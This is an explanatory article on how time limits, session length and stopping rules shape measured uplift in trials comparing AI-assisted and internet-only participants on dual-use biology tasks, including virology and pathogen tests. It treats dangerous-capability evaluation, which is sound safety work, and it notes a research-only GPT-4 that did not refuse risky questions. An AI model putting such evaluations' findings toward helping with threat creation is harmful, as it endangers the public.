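# Time Limits and Session Structure in Trials Comparing AI Assistance with Internet Search in Biology

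## What these trials compare and how their time is counted

An internet-control trial measures how much AI models help people with a task beyond what web access already gives them. Researchers split participants into two groups, usually at random, and give both the same tasks. Both groups may search the web, and one may also use AI models, chiefly large language models (LLMs) such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Experts or a computer score the work, and the researchers compare the groups. Since 2023, several teams have run such trials on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge and laboratory skills that serve medicine and ordinary research but could also help someone do harm.

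The groups in these trials are called arms, a term from clinical research. The *internet-only arm* is the control group, which may search the web but may not use AI models. The *AI-assisted arm* may use both. *Uplift* is how much better the AI-assisted arm does than the internet-only arm, as a difference or a ratio, so people in the field often call these experiments human uplift studies.

AI developers run these trials because many have committed to testing new models for dangerous capabilities, and a test with people is closer to real misuse than a quiz given to the model alone. Governments want the results because well-documented evidence protects them against both too much caution and too little, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests.

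### The internet as the yardstick

By 2023 several groups had shown that chatbots could produce alarming biological information on request. This is limited evidence of danger, because a search engine may turn up the same material. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) therefore made it a design principle to measure risk as improvement over existing resources, especially the internet. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found that their models sometimes gave troubling answers, but that these mostly repeated what was already online.

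Participants in the AI-assisted arm can still search the web, so these trials measure what AI adds to a search engine for people who are free to ignore the AI if they find it useless. Some participants do ignore it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, found that use within the AI-assisted arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

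Researchers now have to take steps to keep AI out of an internet-only arm, since search engines print AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues used firewalls on the participants' devices and on the network to block every AI tool they knew of, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm still admitted to occasional AI use in an exit survey. Leaving those four out changed none of the conclusions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used a lighter method. Participants searched through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out, and the researchers logged every call to the models on their own platform. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out AI use elsewhere. If AI helps at all, such use raises the internet-only scores and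 shrinks the measured uplift, and participants have more opportunities for it in a trial that runs for weeks than in one that lasts an afternoon.

Scoring methods depend on the task. Mouton and colleagues had eight experts score written plans on a nine-point scale. OpenAI had biosecurity specialists mark written answers from 1 to 10 against a rubric, without telling them which arm an answer came from. Most of the task sets Zhang and colleagues used consist of questions with an answer key. In the Active Site laboratory, staff measured participants' samples with instruments and checked the readings against thresholds.

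Trials report uplift in different units, which can make the same result look modest or dramatic. Zhang and colleagues report that AI access made novices 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy in their trial rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer in the two arms. All of these figures are correct, but one trial's odds ratio is not comparable with another's difference in points. Uplift can also be negative, as in the trial by Mouton and colleagues, where AI-assisted teams scored 0.22 points lower than internet-only teams, a difference well within chance.

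Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND researchers mean any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute means the misuse of AI by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has meant the improvement of one model over another, with no human participants involved.

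### What "ten hours" can mean

Reports of these trials usually give one figure for time. At least six quantities could stand behind it.

The *time limit* is the maximum working time that the researchers allow a participant or a team. It can apply to a single task or to several tasks together. OpenAI allowed five hours for a set of five tasks, so a participant who finished an easy one quickly had more time for a hard one. Zhang and colleagues set a limit for each task, allowing an hour and a half for each question in four of their eight task sets and 13 hours for the longest task. Those 13 hours consisted of two hours of reading, one hour for the first part of the task, and up to two hours for each of the five remaining parts, so nobody could spend more than two hours on the part they found hardest.

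*Time used* is the working time that participants spend before they stop or someone stops them. In the trial of Zhang and colleagues, people paused a timer during breaks, and a task ended when the time ran out or when the participant judged that they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. Time used could therefore differ by hours between two people under the same limit. Hong and colleagues measured it less directly, counting a four-hour session as attended if the participant was present for at least 3 hours and 36 minutes. People attended 37 of 39 sessions on average by this count, which measures presence better than effort.

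The *calendar span* is the number of days or weeks over which the working hours are spread. A long span gives people time to think about a problem between sessions, or to forget what they learned. They can also read in the evenings unless the rules forbid it, as they did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The AI can also change during a long trial. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the end of Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the AI-assisted arm received it immediately.

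*Session length* is how long people work at a stretch. It affects how tired they get, which the total number of hours doesn't show. The five hours in OpenAI's trial were a single supervised session, whereas Hong and colleagues brought people in for four hours a day, five days a week.

*Person-hours* are the total hours worked by all members of a team. Mouton and colleagues allowed each member of a three-person team 80 hours, so a team could spend up to 240 person-hours on a single plan. In OpenAI's trial, a participant working alone had five hours.

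Participants also spend time waiting for AI tools to work. This matters little with ordinary chatbots, which answer quickly. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the AI-assisted arm also had Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web by itself and returns a long report. It was limited to one request an hour, and participants used it in 37.5% of the AI-assisted tasks. A participant who only waits for the report loses part of the time limit, while one who reads a paper in the meantime gets extra searching done that isn't counted as time spent. The internet-only arm has no equivalent, so the two arms can spend the same amount of time but do quite different amounts of searching.

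Take two invented trials, both of which allow 10 hours:

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 10 hours per person | 10 hours per person |
| Time used, on average | 9.5 hours per person | 6 hours per person |
| Calendar span | 1 day | 5 weeks |
| Session length | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Team size | 1 | 3 |
| Person-hours worked | 9.5 | 18 |
| AI working while people wait | 2 minutes | 2 hours |

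Both summaries could truthfully state that participants had ten hours. In trial A, people worked almost to the end of a very long day, and more time might well have changed their scores. In trial B, they stopped with four hours left, after nearly twice as much human effort as in trial A, and each person spent a third of their six hours waiting for a machine. A difference in uplift between the trials could come from any row of the table except the first.

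### Why the hours change the result

Suppose a task takes people six hours with the web alone and three hours with AI as well. The uplift measured in a trial then depends on when researchers stop the session, even though the people and the AI are the same. After two hours, nobody in either arm has finished, so the trial shows no uplift. After four hours, everyone in the AI-assisted arm has finished and nobody in the internet-only arm has, so the uplift is as large as the scale allows. After eight hours, everyone in both arms has finished, and the trial again shows no uplift. Real participants vary in speed, so the measured uplift would rise and fall more gradually.

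The example assumes that AI only makes people faster, but it may also let them solve problems they would never have solved with a search engine. In that case, extra hours would not close the gap. A group's *plateau* is the score it would reach with unlimited time. AI may raise the plateau, or it may only help people reach the same one sooner. The difference matters for misuse, because a patient person can make up for slowness but not for a lower plateau. A single score taken at a single time limit cannot distinguish the two effects.

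The invented trial shows no uplift at two hours or at eight, for reasons that have little to do with how good the AI is. A *floor effect* or *ceiling effect* occurs when a difference between groups disappears because scores bunch at the bottom or the top of the scale. A long time limit does not necessarily prevent floor effects. Hong and colleagues offered 156 hours in the laboratory, but only 5.2% of the AI-assisted arm and 6.6% of the internet-only arm completed the core sequence of tasks.

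A *binding limit* is a time limit that stops people who would have gone on and scored higher. A limit does not bind a participant who gives up in the sixth hour of ten, or one who runs out of time while tidying a finished answer. Researchers cannot observe what people would have scored with another hour, so they have to infer it. One clue is how many participants ran out of time. A better one is whether scores were still rising when the time ran out. To see that, researchers need *interim answers*, which are participants' best answers recorded at set moments before the end of the task. Without them, each arm has scores from only one point in time. Zhang and colleagues collected an interim answer every 30 minutes, along with a rating of the participant's confidence.

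A time limit also makes speed harder to measure. When time runs out before a participant finishes a task, the researchers have only a *censored time*, meaning they know the task would have taken longer than the observed period but not how much longer. Dropping these participants from the average can mislead. If only the two fastest people in the internet-only arm finish, in three hours, while nearly everyone in the AI-assisted arm finishes, in an average of four, comparing only the finishers will make AI look like a hindrance.

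The obstacles to giving every participant plenty of time are mostly practical. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), participants in laboratory trials need direct observation, both for safety and to collect data, and the trials are expensive and slow. OpenAI chose a five-hour limit for security reasons and acknowledged that a malicious actor would face no such limit. The number of hours in a published trial therefore often reflects how long the researchers could supervise participants, and may not be an estimate of how long the task takes.

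A reader of one of these trials therefore needs to know how additional hours affect each arm's score, whether participants reached the time limit, and whether the researchers measured speed or only the finished work. These details matter most when comparing trials, because the maximum time a trial allowed one person for its tasks ranges from 5 to 156 hours.

| Trial | Time limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 hours |
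| RAND: Mouton and colleagues | 80 hours per person over seven weeks |
| Scale AI and SecureBio: Zhang and colleagues | up to 13 hours, depending on the task |
| Active Site: Hong and colleagues | 39 sessions of 4 hours |

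## How scores rise with hours, with and without AI

A trial that stops after five hours and one that stops after eighty measure scores at different points in time. Whether their results should agree depends on how each arm's score rises between those points. A simple formula can illustrate this, though nobody has shown that people working on biology tasks follow it, and the numbers used with it are invented.

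Score after T hours = P × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

P is the group's plateau, and τ (tau) is its pace in hours, so a smaller τ means a faster group. The constant e is about 2.718. The part in brackets starts at zero and rises towards one over time. A group reaches 63% of its plateau after τ hours, 86% after 2τ and 95% after 3τ. For a question with a single right answer, P is the share of people who would ever find it. Among those who will find it but have not done so yet, the same fraction succeed each hour.

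The formula comes from psychology, where it describes how people's accuracy in quick judgements improves as they take longer. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews a century of such experiments. Psychologists usually add a third number, a starting delay during which people can do no better than guess. These judgements take less than a second, so the formula applies only loosely to biology tasks, but delays occur in long tasks too. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, one internet-only participant on the longest task reported being stuck for the first 15 to 30 minutes and making decent progress only after 45. The formula above omits the delay to keep the arithmetic short.

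### When AI only makes people faster

Suppose both arms plateau at 8 points out of 10, and the internet-only arm has a pace of 4 hours, which AI reduces to 2.

| Hours | Internet-only score | AI-assisted score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.15 | 1.4 | 1.78 |
| 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 5.71 | 7.34 | 1.6 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 7.34 | 7.95 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| 80 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

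After ten hours the internet-only arm has the score that the AI-assisted arm had after five, and by 80 hours the difference has gone.

The moment of greatest difference has an exact formula. Call the internet-only pace τ₁ and the AI-assisted pace τ₂. The difference after T hours is then

P × (e^(−T/τ₁) − e^(−T/τ₂))

It grows while the AI-assisted arm is gaining points faster and shrinks once the internet-only arm is, so it peaks when the two gain at the same rate. An arm with pace τ gains (P/τ) × e^(−T/τ) points an hour. Setting the two rates equal gives

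(P/τ₁) × e^(−T/τ₁) = (P/τ₂) × e^(−T/τ₂)

P cancels, and what remains rearranges to e^(T/τ₂ − T/τ₁) = τ₁/τ₂. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the peak time:

T* = τ₁τ₂/(τ₁ − τ₂) × ln(τ₁/τ₂)

With paces of 4 and 2 hours this is 8/2 × 0.693, or about 2.8 hours.

P cancels, so the timing of the peak depends only on the two paces and is proportional to them. For a task ten times as slow, with paces of 40 and 20 hours, the peak comes at about 28 hours. A five-hour session on that task would show a difference of only 0.8 points, which would still be growing. On the faster task, a five-hour session ends after the peak. Researchers can't know whether a session will end before or after the peak unless they have some idea of the pace.

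The ratio of the two arms' scores starts at 2, the ratio of their paces, and falls from the first minute. Uplift reported as a ratio will therefore be largest in the shortest session, when both arms have scored very little, while uplift reported as a difference in points will be largest in a session of intermediate length.

### When AI changes what people can reach

Now suppose that AI leaves the pace at 4 hours for everyone but raises the plateau from 4 points to 7. The AI-assisted arm then leads the internet-only arm by 0.7 points after one hour, 2.1 after five, 2.8 after ten and 3.0 after 80. Because the difference grows with time, a short trial would understate this kind of help, although the ratio of the two scores stays at 1.75 throughout.

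AI might also lower the plateau if people who rely on it early think less for themselves. If the AI-assisted arm has a plateau of 6 points and a pace of 2 hours, and the internet-only arm has a plateau of 8 points and a pace of 4 hours, AI users lead for about the first 4.4 hours and trail from then on. At hour ten, they are 1.4 points behind.

There is some evidence of this outside biology. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read a set of partly conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began without it. With 30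 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes considerably helped those who began without the chatbot and did little for the rest. However, participants without a chatbot worked from supplied documents, and half an hour is very short compared with the biology trials, so the study suggests that the curves can cross but is a weaker guide to where they would cross in biology.

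METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found another crossing in RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research problems. It gave the problems to human experts and to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step work on a computer by themselves. The agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had 32. In the formula's terms, the agents had a fast pace and a low plateau. RE-Bench compared AI agents with people, though, rather than people using AI with people working without it.

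That result is also out of date. METR has since moved to a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as models appear, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A time horizon is not a score at a fixed budget, so it doesn't show whether today's agents would still fall behind experts at 32 hours. But they are much stronger than the agents of 2024, so the old crossing point is a poor guide to them.

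If neither arm can do a task, both plateaus are zero, or too low for the scale to register, and the difference between the arms is zero at every hour. The core sequence in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this: only a few people in either arm finished it in eight weeks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on that trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues, attributes the low completion to the manual skills required, and notes that participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

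### Why one time limit can't tell these cases apart

When a trial finds no difference and the researchers report the scores, readers can tell whether both arms are near the top or the bottom of the scale. Other cases are harder to interpret, because different curves of score against hours can pass through the same points.

In the speed-only trial, the internet-only arm has 5.7 points at five hours and the AI-assisted arm has 7.3. A hypothetical second trial would produce the same five-hour scores if both arms worked at a pace of 2 hours but had different plateaus, 6.2 for the internet-only arm and 8 for the AI-assisted arm. A researcher who measured only at five hours could not tell the two trials apart. After 80 hours, the arms would have equal scores in the speed-only trial but differ by 1.8 points in the second. AI would therefore give a patient attacker a lasting advantage only in the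 second trial.

Better scoring or more participants would not fix this. Each arm has two unknowns, its plateau and its pace, and one score can't determine both. In the example, a second score at ten hours would have helped, since the differences there are 0.6 and 1.8. The starting delay adds a third unknown, which fits Heitz's remark that as few as three deadlines are enough to describe such a curve mathematically. Many of the psychologists he reviews used five to eight.

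One of his own experiments shows why it helps to measure at several deadlines. He and a colleague compared people who score high and low on tests of working memory, using a simple letter-spotting task with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups were near chance at the shortest deadlines and about equally accurate at the longest, but their accuracy rose at different rates in between. A single deadline in the middle would have shown only that one group did better.

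### Collecting answers along the way

The most direct way to draw the curve of scores against hours is to give different groups different time limits, as Zhi and colleagues did. Each participant then supplies only one point, which can take 13 hours of their time. Collecting interim answers takes far less participant time, because one person supplies the whole curve.

Interim answers should, however, score somewhat lower than answers in a trial that really ended at that moment, because a participant who knows that twelve hours remain has little reason to polish an answer at the half-hour mark. The nearest evidence comes from psychology. Heitz describes a study in which the same people did the same task under fixed deadlines and under a signal that cut them off at an unpredictable moment. The two curves of score against time were surprisingly similar, though scores were somewhat lower under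 the signal. It is unknown whether the same holds for a task of several hours. Stopping to write an answer may also change the work that follows, since people can become attached to a guess once they have written it down.

Researchers also have to decide how to count people who finish early. Suppose the able participants solve a problem in an hour and leave. If the average at hour three includes only those still working, who are stuck, the curve falls even though nobody's answer got worse. Counting each person's last answer at every later hour avoids this.

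Sorting people by how long they took can also produce a misleading curve of score against time. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* recounts that the psychologist Wickelgren, who argued in 1977 that whole curves were far more informative than single results, distinguished curves built by changing the conditions from curves built by sorting the answers afterwards. In Heitz's simulated data, longer deadlines improved accuracy by construction, yet within each deadline the slower answers could be less accurate because wrong answers took longer. Zhang and colleagues' plots of final scores against submission time for each set of tasks have this problem, but their interim answers don't.

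The interval between measurements also matters. Zhang and colleagues' half-hour interval gives a dense curve for a 13-hour task but only about three points for a 90-minute one. If the pace on a short question is 20 minutes, people will have gone 78% of the way to their plateau before the first measurement.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

Zhang and colleagues wanted to learn from the interim answers when AI helps most, when its help levels off and when it starts to do harm. They recruited two cohorts of novices. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching arms with each question. Another 47 people, with training in science or engineering and some Python programming experience, did long coding tasks. Most did one task in one arm.

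| Task set | Kind of task | Time limit per task | Tasks | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | Coding, in six parts | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |
| World Class Biology | Short written answers | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| ABC-Bench | Coding | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard general exam questions | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
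| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Choose every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choose every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |

The headline figure of 13 hours therefore applies to one task out of 210.

Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, for an overall odds ratio of 4.16. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values the data reasonably support) runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, but even the low end is a large advantage. The AI-assisted arm did better on seven of the eight sets. It scored 27.7% against 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 41.3% against 10.4% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The widest gap was on one of the three ABC-Bench tasks, 77.8% against 16.7%. Both arms scored zero on another ABC-Bench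 task, where one internet-only participant described watching a whole video course to understand a basic tool and said it still didn't help.

AI-assisted scores rose over time on most task sets, including World Class Biology and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, while internet-only scores stayed largely flat. On the questions that asked for every correct statement, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes would turn a participant's answer into the right one, which gives credit for nearly correct answers. By that count, the AI-assisted arm was ahead at every checkpoint, including the one at 30 minutes. Scale Labs, the company's research group, writes in its own summary that the advantage generally lasted and often grew as people spent longer on a task.

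This looks much more like a difference in where scores level off than in how fast they rise. If AI only made people faster, scores in the internet-only arm should also have been rising and eventually caught up.

### What the flat line could mean

A flat line at 5% could also mean that the internet-only arm's scores were rising extremely slowly. Suppose novices with a search engine could eventually answer every question, with a pace of 40 hours. The formula then gives them 1% after half an hour, 4% after an hour and a half, and 86% after 80 hours. With one or two people on each question, nobody could distinguish the first two scores from no progress. A determined person might plan to study a subject for weeks, and trials with limits of 1.5 to 13 hours can't rule out that this would work.

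The difficulty of the questions makes the line even harder to interpret. Someone guessing at random on a question with four statements to accept or reject gets all four right one time in 16, or about 6%, and with ten statements, one time in 1,024. A score of 5.1% may therefore include a fair amount of luck, and a group can learn quite a lot about virology before it starts getting every statement in a question right. Counting near misses makes the scores easier to interpret.

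Motivation is another worry. Zhang and colleagues paid the question-answering cohort $28 an hour and the coding cohort $50, and most people on the written tasks received nothing extra for a good score. The researchers saw this as protection against cheating, and it probably was. But a participant who had no AI and no idea how to proceed also had little reason to spend a third hour on papers they could not follow. Someone with a strong purpose of their own might have kept going and scored higher. The AI-assisted arm had the same pay, but it is easier to stay busy when a chatbot answers every question, so weak incentives could plausibly lower the internet-only arm's scores more.

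The stopping rule adds to the problem because it relied on participants' judgement of their own progress, and that judgement was poor. Of the answers that people marked as 100% certain, about 45% were right in the AI-assisted arm and about 35% in the internet-only arm. Some people in both arms must have stopped early with a wrong answer they felt sure of, so the point at which they stopped is weak evidence of where their scores would have levelled off.

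Two features of the design may instead have raised the internet-only arm's scores. The ten people in the first cohort switched between arms, so anything they learned from an AI on one question could help them on the next one without it. A few participants also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers for Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at answers for LAB-Bench. More hours of searching give people more chances to find an answer key, which would make scores rise with time even if participants were no better at working out the answers.

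### The long virology task

Long-Form Virology, the task with the 13-hour limit, went against the trend. The internet-only arm scored 0.582 and the AI-assisted arm 0.534, but with only fifteen participants in total, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI-assisted scores also fell slightly over time.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper at the start reduced AI's advantage. AI is good at finding the right source, but with the paper supplied, the task was mainly one of close reading. In the formula's terms, the paper raised the internet-only arm's plateau and shortened its delay. One internet-only participant remarked that AI seemed less necessary here than on tasks that require a lot of information. The explanation is reasonable, and it implies that an attacker who already has the right paper may gain less from AI than the other results suggest.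 But it is a guess made after the results were known, and the task also differed from the others in its length, its separate time limits for each part, and its participants. Testing the guess would require running the task with and without the paper.

The slight decline in scores is hard to interpret because participants did the six parts in a fixed order. Scores could have fallen because the later parts were harder, rather than because participants were thinking less well. The AI-assisted arm did better on the fourth part, and the internet-only arm did better on the second, third and fifth. The instructions for the sixth part mistakenly omitted a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria, so the researchers scored participants on the other seven.

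### The rising line on the AI side

It is unclear why AI-assisted scores would take hours to rise, since AI models answer in seconds or minutes. On several task sets, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. The best model scored 0.492 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, against 0.253 for AI-assisted novices, and 0.605 on LAB-Bench, against 0.422. A participant who pasted in the question and copied the answer would have matched the model's score almost at once.

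Most people didn't simply accept the models' answers. Around 80% asked a model for a direct answer at some point, but 83% tried to check what it told them, and about half voiced doubt over which of several models to believe. Part of the rise over time may therefore be people gradually accepting an answer that was on their screen in the first ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with AI scored 0.278 there, compared with 0.211 for the best model alone, so working with the models for hours added something on some questions.

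This part of the curve will probably go out of date fastest, because the participants used 2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on testing AI models in biology, describes many of these tests as close to saturated, meaning that current models get nearly everything right. With a current model, the AI-assisted curve could start near its plateau, depending mainly on how readily people believed the model's answers.

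### Novices against experts

Novices with AI reportedly outscored human experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, the claim that drew the most attention. They scored 0.413 against the experts' 0.310 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and 0.277 against 0.222 on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 0.325 to 0.253.

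The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except AI and colleagues. The novices had up to 90 minutes, three to six times as long. If the experts used their full 30 minutes and worked at a pace of 25 minutes, the formula implies that with 90 minutes they would have scored about 0.43 and 0.31 on those two tests, ahead of the novices on both. At a pace of 15 minutes, they would have gained much less and the novices would have kept their lead. Nobody measured the experts' pace, so either is possible. Experts may also gain little from extra time, since they often know the answer or know that they don't.

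Novices with AI and up to 90 minutes did better on these questions than experts with no AI and 30 minutes or less. That is still remarkable for people with degrees in English and film, but it doesn't show that AI brings novices up to the level where experts' scores would plateau. To test that, researchers would have to give the experts the same 90 minutes and collect their interim answers too. The comparison between the two novice arms doesn't have this weakness, because both worked under the same limits.

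## OpenAI's five-hour sessions, a limit few participants reached

OpenAI's trial, published on 31 January 2024, had the shortest time limit of the four trials, yet the typical participant finished with nearly two hours left. This makes it a good case for studying what a time limit does when hardly anyone reaches it.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university course in biology. The student-level group had a median age of 25 and turned out to be more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to each arm. The AI-assisted experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that did not refuse risky questions, while the AI-assisted student-level participants used the standard version.

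Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage in making a biological threat, and every participant attempted all five. Each task concerned a different organism and a different process, so nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Participants took the tasks in random order, so any improvement in searching or using the model during the session would be spread across all the tasks.

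Participants did all this in one live session, limited to five hours partly because of strict security rules. The experts worked in a secure facility without their phones while a proctor watched their screens, and participants could reach the models only through a protected connection that OpenAI kept open for the length of the experiment. These arrangements would have been hard to keep up for weeks, which is how long RAND's teams could work under its looser rules. Cost also mattered, since OpenAI lists the time each participant needs among the main expenses of such a trial.

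### Where three hours went

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 in the AI-assisted arm | Research-only | Standard |
| Median time to finish | 3.03 hours | 3.16 hours |
| Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 (10-point scale) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness with GPT-4 (10-point scale) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average, and OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 shortened this for either group. Participants with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per task, so they seem to have replaced some searching with chatting.

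Five tasks at 20 to 30 minutes each come to between 1.7 and 2.5 hours, but the median participant took more than three hours. OpenAI does not account for the difference, which is somewhere between half an hour and an hour and a half. Comparing averages with medians is unlikely to explain it, because a few very slow participants would pull the average total above the median and make the gap wider. Breaks may account for some of it, as may the questionnaires in which participants rated the difficulty of each task and described their background. Participants were also trained beforehand on confidentiality and on using language models, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the session time included that training.

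If the missing time was all breaks and paperwork, the task times cover all of the work. But if participants did some of their reading or thinking between tasks, the finding that GPT-4 saved no time is based on only part of their work.

### The accuracy gains

The gains in accuracy were small, and none was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. The correction is needed because comparing two groups in enough ways will turn up a difference by luck. OpenAI used the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups could give 50 comparisons, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.001.

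Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected mainly to the statistical correction, because it changed what counted as a significant result. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also accepts that in a safety test, missing a danger may be worse than raising a false alarm, and ordinary significance testing mainly guards against false alarms.

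With 25 people in each arm of each group, the trial could detect only very large effects in any case. The data are consistent with a true gain of one point for experts, or a much smaller one. Those disputing the statistics accepted the scores as given, but the scores depended on when participants decided to stop.

### Speed tests and power tests

Examiners have worried about time limits for about a century, a history Daniel Jurich tells in Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020). In 1950 the psychologist Gulliksen formalised the distinction between speed tests and power tests. A pure speed test has questions that everyone could answer correctly but a time limit so strict that few people finish, so the score reflects how fast someone works. A pure power test has questions of varying difficulty and no time limit, so the score reflects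 how much someone can do. Most real examinations mix the two, usually because rooms and supervisors cost money.

OpenAI wanted something close to a power test, which measures what people can do without time pressure. The trial was meant to test whether people could find and assemble the right information, and an attacker who needs an extra afternoon to do that is almost as dangerous. If the five-hour limit had cut many people off, the trial would have partly measured speed.

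The usual check on a time limit is a rule of thumb that Swineford published in 1956 in a manual of the American testing organisation ETS. A test counts as unspeeded, meaning that its time limit had little effect on scores, when everyone reaches at least 75% of the questions and at least 80% of people reach all of them. Cintron (2021), in *Methods for Measuring Speededness*, traces the 80% figure back to at least 1949 and notes that such rules are still in use. Jurich's chapter presents the two conditions as alternatives in a summary table but requires both in the main text. The ETS wording in *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (2016), a review of research on timing in tests, also requires both.

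In OpenAI's trial, 98% of participants finished, far above the required 80%. Even if both people who ran out of time were in the same arm of the same group, 92% of that arm would still have finished. The 75% condition is harder to check because it requires everyone to reach at least the fourth of the five tasks, and OpenAI doesn't report how far those two got. If either was still on the third task, the trial technically fails the rule, but it seems fair to say that it meets the rule in substance.

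### What the rule misses

Swineford herself warned that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Rindler raised a more serious objection in 1979. These rules assume that people fully considered every question they answered, but people who see time running out will hurry or guess, and they still count as having finished.

In 1995 Schnipke studied the response times of 7,218 people on two sections of the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. The sections were essentially unspeeded by Swineford's rule, yet on a few questions as many as 20% of people answered too quickly to have considered the question, and their answers were about as accurate as random choices.

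Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Half the participants took longer than the median of about three hours, and the published summary figures don't show how much longer. Some may have rushed their fifth answer just before the five-hour limit. The tasks came in random order, so hurry should show up as worse results on whichever task came last, although tiredness would have the same effect. Hurry probably didn't affect most participants, since someone who spends half an hour on a task when the limit allows an hour for each isn't short of time.

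People can also pace themselves from the start. In an experiment described by Jurich, Harik and colleagues gave randomly chosen examinees sections of different lengths. Those with longer sections did worse even on early questions, apparently because they had worked out how little time they had for each one. A time limit can therefore lower the scores even of people who finish. The pressure at OpenAI was probably mild, but hearing that they had five hours for five tasks may still have given participants an idea of how much work each answer deserved.

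### Stopping with two hours left

Most of OpenAI's participants who stopped early could still have improved their answers. On four of the five tasks, very few people scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

Swineford's rule can't detect this, because it was meant for candidates who want the highest score they can get. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* (2018) states that a power test relies on the people taking it to put accuracy ahead of speed. If they don't, a test with a generous limit isn't really a power test. Everyone finishes and the rule is met, but the scores show what people could do in the time they chose to spend.

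In *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman (2013) gave 44 students a series of word puzzles and asked them every 15 seconds how confident they were in their current answer. Confidence rose as they worked on a puzzle, but the answers that took longest were the ones they were least confident in when they submitted them. In one group, students who were about 33% confident near the start of a puzzle kept thinking, but on their slowest puzzles they submitted answers at that same level of confidence. Ackerman's explanation is that people lower their standard for a good enough answer as time passes. Half the students had a "don't know" button, and they still submitted answers they doubted.

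Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, adds two further reasons for stopping, a personal time limit, which was already part of her earlier model, and a level of confidence below which people give up. In three experiments with 596 people, this level stayed much the same across tasks and incentives. The tasks were puzzles and general knowledge questions, which are very different from half an hour of virology research, but she reports that the model with a falling standard and a personal time limit has also held for web searches.

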